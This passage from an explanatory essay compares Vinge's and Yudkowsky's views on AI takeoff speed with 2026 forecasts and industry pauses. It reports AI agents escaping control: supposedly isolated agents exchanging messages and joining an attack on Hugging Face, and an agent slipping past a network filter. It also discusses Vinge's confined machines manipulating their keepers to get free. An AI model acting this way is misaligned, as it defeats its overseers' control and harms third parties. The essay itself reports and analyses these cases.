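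His signs of failure have held up less well. In 2005 he listed large software projects failing, demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law, and software too weak to support radical hardware research. Projects still fail, but Vinge had said some would in any case. Demand for hardware has risen instead. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending 77 per cent above the previous year's.

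The signs are good evidence against the particular failure Vinge feared most but poor evidence about speed, because trained networks would be useful whether progress was fast or slow. In 2005 he described a hard takeoff as one that might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors, so by his own definition full employment and a shortage of researchers are no reassurance against it. If both slowly disappeared, that would point to a soft takeoff.

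He also suggested in 1993 that radical ideas would become commonplace ever more quickly. Ideas that once took decades to spread seemed to him to need only eighteen months, though he admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age. Nobody has found a good way to measure this sign.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky had just turned 19 when he made his five-year forecast. He expected that he would soon build the AI and that it would act well. Over the next ten years he gave up most of these beliefs, but he still expected a sudden jump in AI capability.

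Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes a 2001 document in which the Singularity Institute expected its AI to pass human ability between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". By 2008, Yudkowsky no longer offered such a date.

His view of the outcome changed more. In September 2008 he published a series of posts on Overcoming Bias about his earlier mistakes. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* describes how he had treated morality as a mystery that a superintelligence would solve, and had concluded that the best thing anyone could do was build one quickly. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that he could have destroyed the world if he had been more capable. He thought the only rule that would have protected him in his ignorance was to refuse to go ahead until he positively knew it was safe.

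He deserves credit for publishing this, since few forecasters explain their errors in such detail. However, the explanations are about goals and his own competence. A person can discover that a superintelligence need not be kind without learning anything about how fast it would arrive. His estimate of one hour to one year rested on what he called an amateur's grasp of fast manufacturing, and he did not offer a better estimate in the posts. He did, however, become less precise about it. In the 2008 debate he allowed that a takeoff might last two years, and in a paper of the same year he declined to give "narrow confidence intervals".

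### Vinge's hope for a soft takeoff

Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge wanted a slow transition but doubted that anyone could choose when it came. In 1993 he argued that progress toward it would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat. He thought each advance in automation brought such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

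Vinge also rejected the two safeguards he knew of. The first, proposed by Drexler, was to confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The second safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

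Confinement has proved difficult even without a great difference in speed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test that July. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. These agents were not superhuman in Vinge's sense, so the case is better evidence about ordinary security than about the fast-thinking prisoner he imagined.

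Vinge thought people could influence only the starting conditions, just as someone who sets off an avalanche can choose the first push but can't stop the snow. He preferred to start with intelligence amplification, because researchers who improved along with their machines could keep up with events for longer, and the internet would let large numbers of thoughtful people watch and advise. He granted that this might not slow the transition at all.

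Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, and that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge accepted the danger but thought secret military research on intelligence amplification was impossible to ban, so the best response was to encourage public research and let as many people as possible benefit.

He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race. He imagined two countries with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race shrinks to a few final hours in which both take very large risks. He thought this might cause human extinction, whereas a nuclear war would probably do little to slow technical progress. When someone asked him in 2007 how long people would be in danger from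 machines clever enough to exterminate them but not yet wise enough to keep them, he said "about four hours." He gave no basis for the figure, and it may have been a joke.

### Assuming the worst about speed

Yudkowsky was not certain that AI could make arbitrarily large jumps in intelligence, but in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) he planned as if it could. He thought such jumps probable, but he also called the assumption conservative and said it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand. A safety method that works for a sudden jump should also work for a slow rise, while a method that needs years of correction would fail in a sudden jump. He therefore ruled out methods that relied on programmers watching the machine, rewriting it against its will or threatening it with force.

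He illustrated the uncertainty with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. His seed AI loop has the same threshold. If each gain led to a further gain 0.9994 times as large, the total would level off at about 1,700 times the first gain, but at 1.0006 it would keep growing. Nobody in 2008 could estimate the figure for AI to within a factor of two, let alone a tenth of a per cent.

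A simple calculation shows how this reasoning works and where it can go wrong. Suppose a precaution sacrifices 1 per cent of everything at stake and cuts the chance of disaster in a hard takeoff from 100 to 50 per cent. It is worth taking if the chance of a hard takeoff is above 2 per cent. But if it also makes disaster 5 percentage points more likely in a soft takeoff, perhaps by putting the technology in too few hands, the chance of a hard takeoff must be above about 11 per cent. So the decision does depend on the probability of a hard takeoff, which the writers could not agree on.

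Narayanan and Kapoor make an objection of this second kind in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would create single points of failure and weaken the many separate defences a society needs if change is gradual. More had a broader complaint about precaution. In his *Proactionary Principle* of 2004, he asks people to count the losses from restricting a technology as well as those from allowing it.

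Expecting AI to improve in large jumps can also change how people behave. Vinge's two countries take enormous risks because both believe the first superintelligence will decide everything. If they expected the leader's advantage to be small and temporary, they would have less reason to take those risks. Planners who persuade governments to prepare for a sudden takeoff may therefore make the arms race worse, unless they also persuade those governments that nobody could control the first superintelligence.

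Yudkowsky wrote that if slow improvement were the more dangerous case in some field, he would demand a plan that still worked if an AI stayed near human level for years. This is a better rule than always assuming the fastest case, because it requires plans that work in both cases. But some decisions can't be made to suit both. For example, a laboratory has to decide whether to publish its safety research or keep it secret, and the right choice may depend on how fast it expects AI to improve.

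### Forecasts in 2026

Informed people still defend a wide range of dates. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. That nine-month gap would count as a hard takeoff, though a slow one. The scenario was not the group's median forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the same group put the doubling time of METR's task horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, a six- to eightfold rise each year.

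In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, 2026) reported that in some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of experts and of "superforecasters", people with good records on earlier questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050.

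Someone could accept both forecasts, because they describe different milestones. The institute's question requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the 2028 extrapolation covers only research projects. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so 2050 may be too late even by its own definition.

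Apart from *AI 2027*, these forecasts give a date for AI reaching some level but no estimate of how long the next step would take. Experts have far more data than Vinge had in 1993, yet the 22-year gap between 2028 and 2050 is nearly as wide as his 25-year window from 2005 to 2030.

### Calls to slow down

Some people building these systems now want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised the same for OpenAI.

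The first step would help most in a takeoff that lasts months, because evaluators would have time to notice something and tell others, but it would do little in a takeoff of 100 hours. The other two steps require rivals to agree, and some do not. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

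Events have given Vinge's argument about competition some support. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Yet companies have sometimes paused on their own. In September OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models after an agent slipped past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. A temporary pause by one company is much easier than the lasting, general halt that Vinge thought impossible.

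Governments have gone less far. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel might help prevent the misunderstandings in Vinge's arms race, if each side believed what the other said. On 26 September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".
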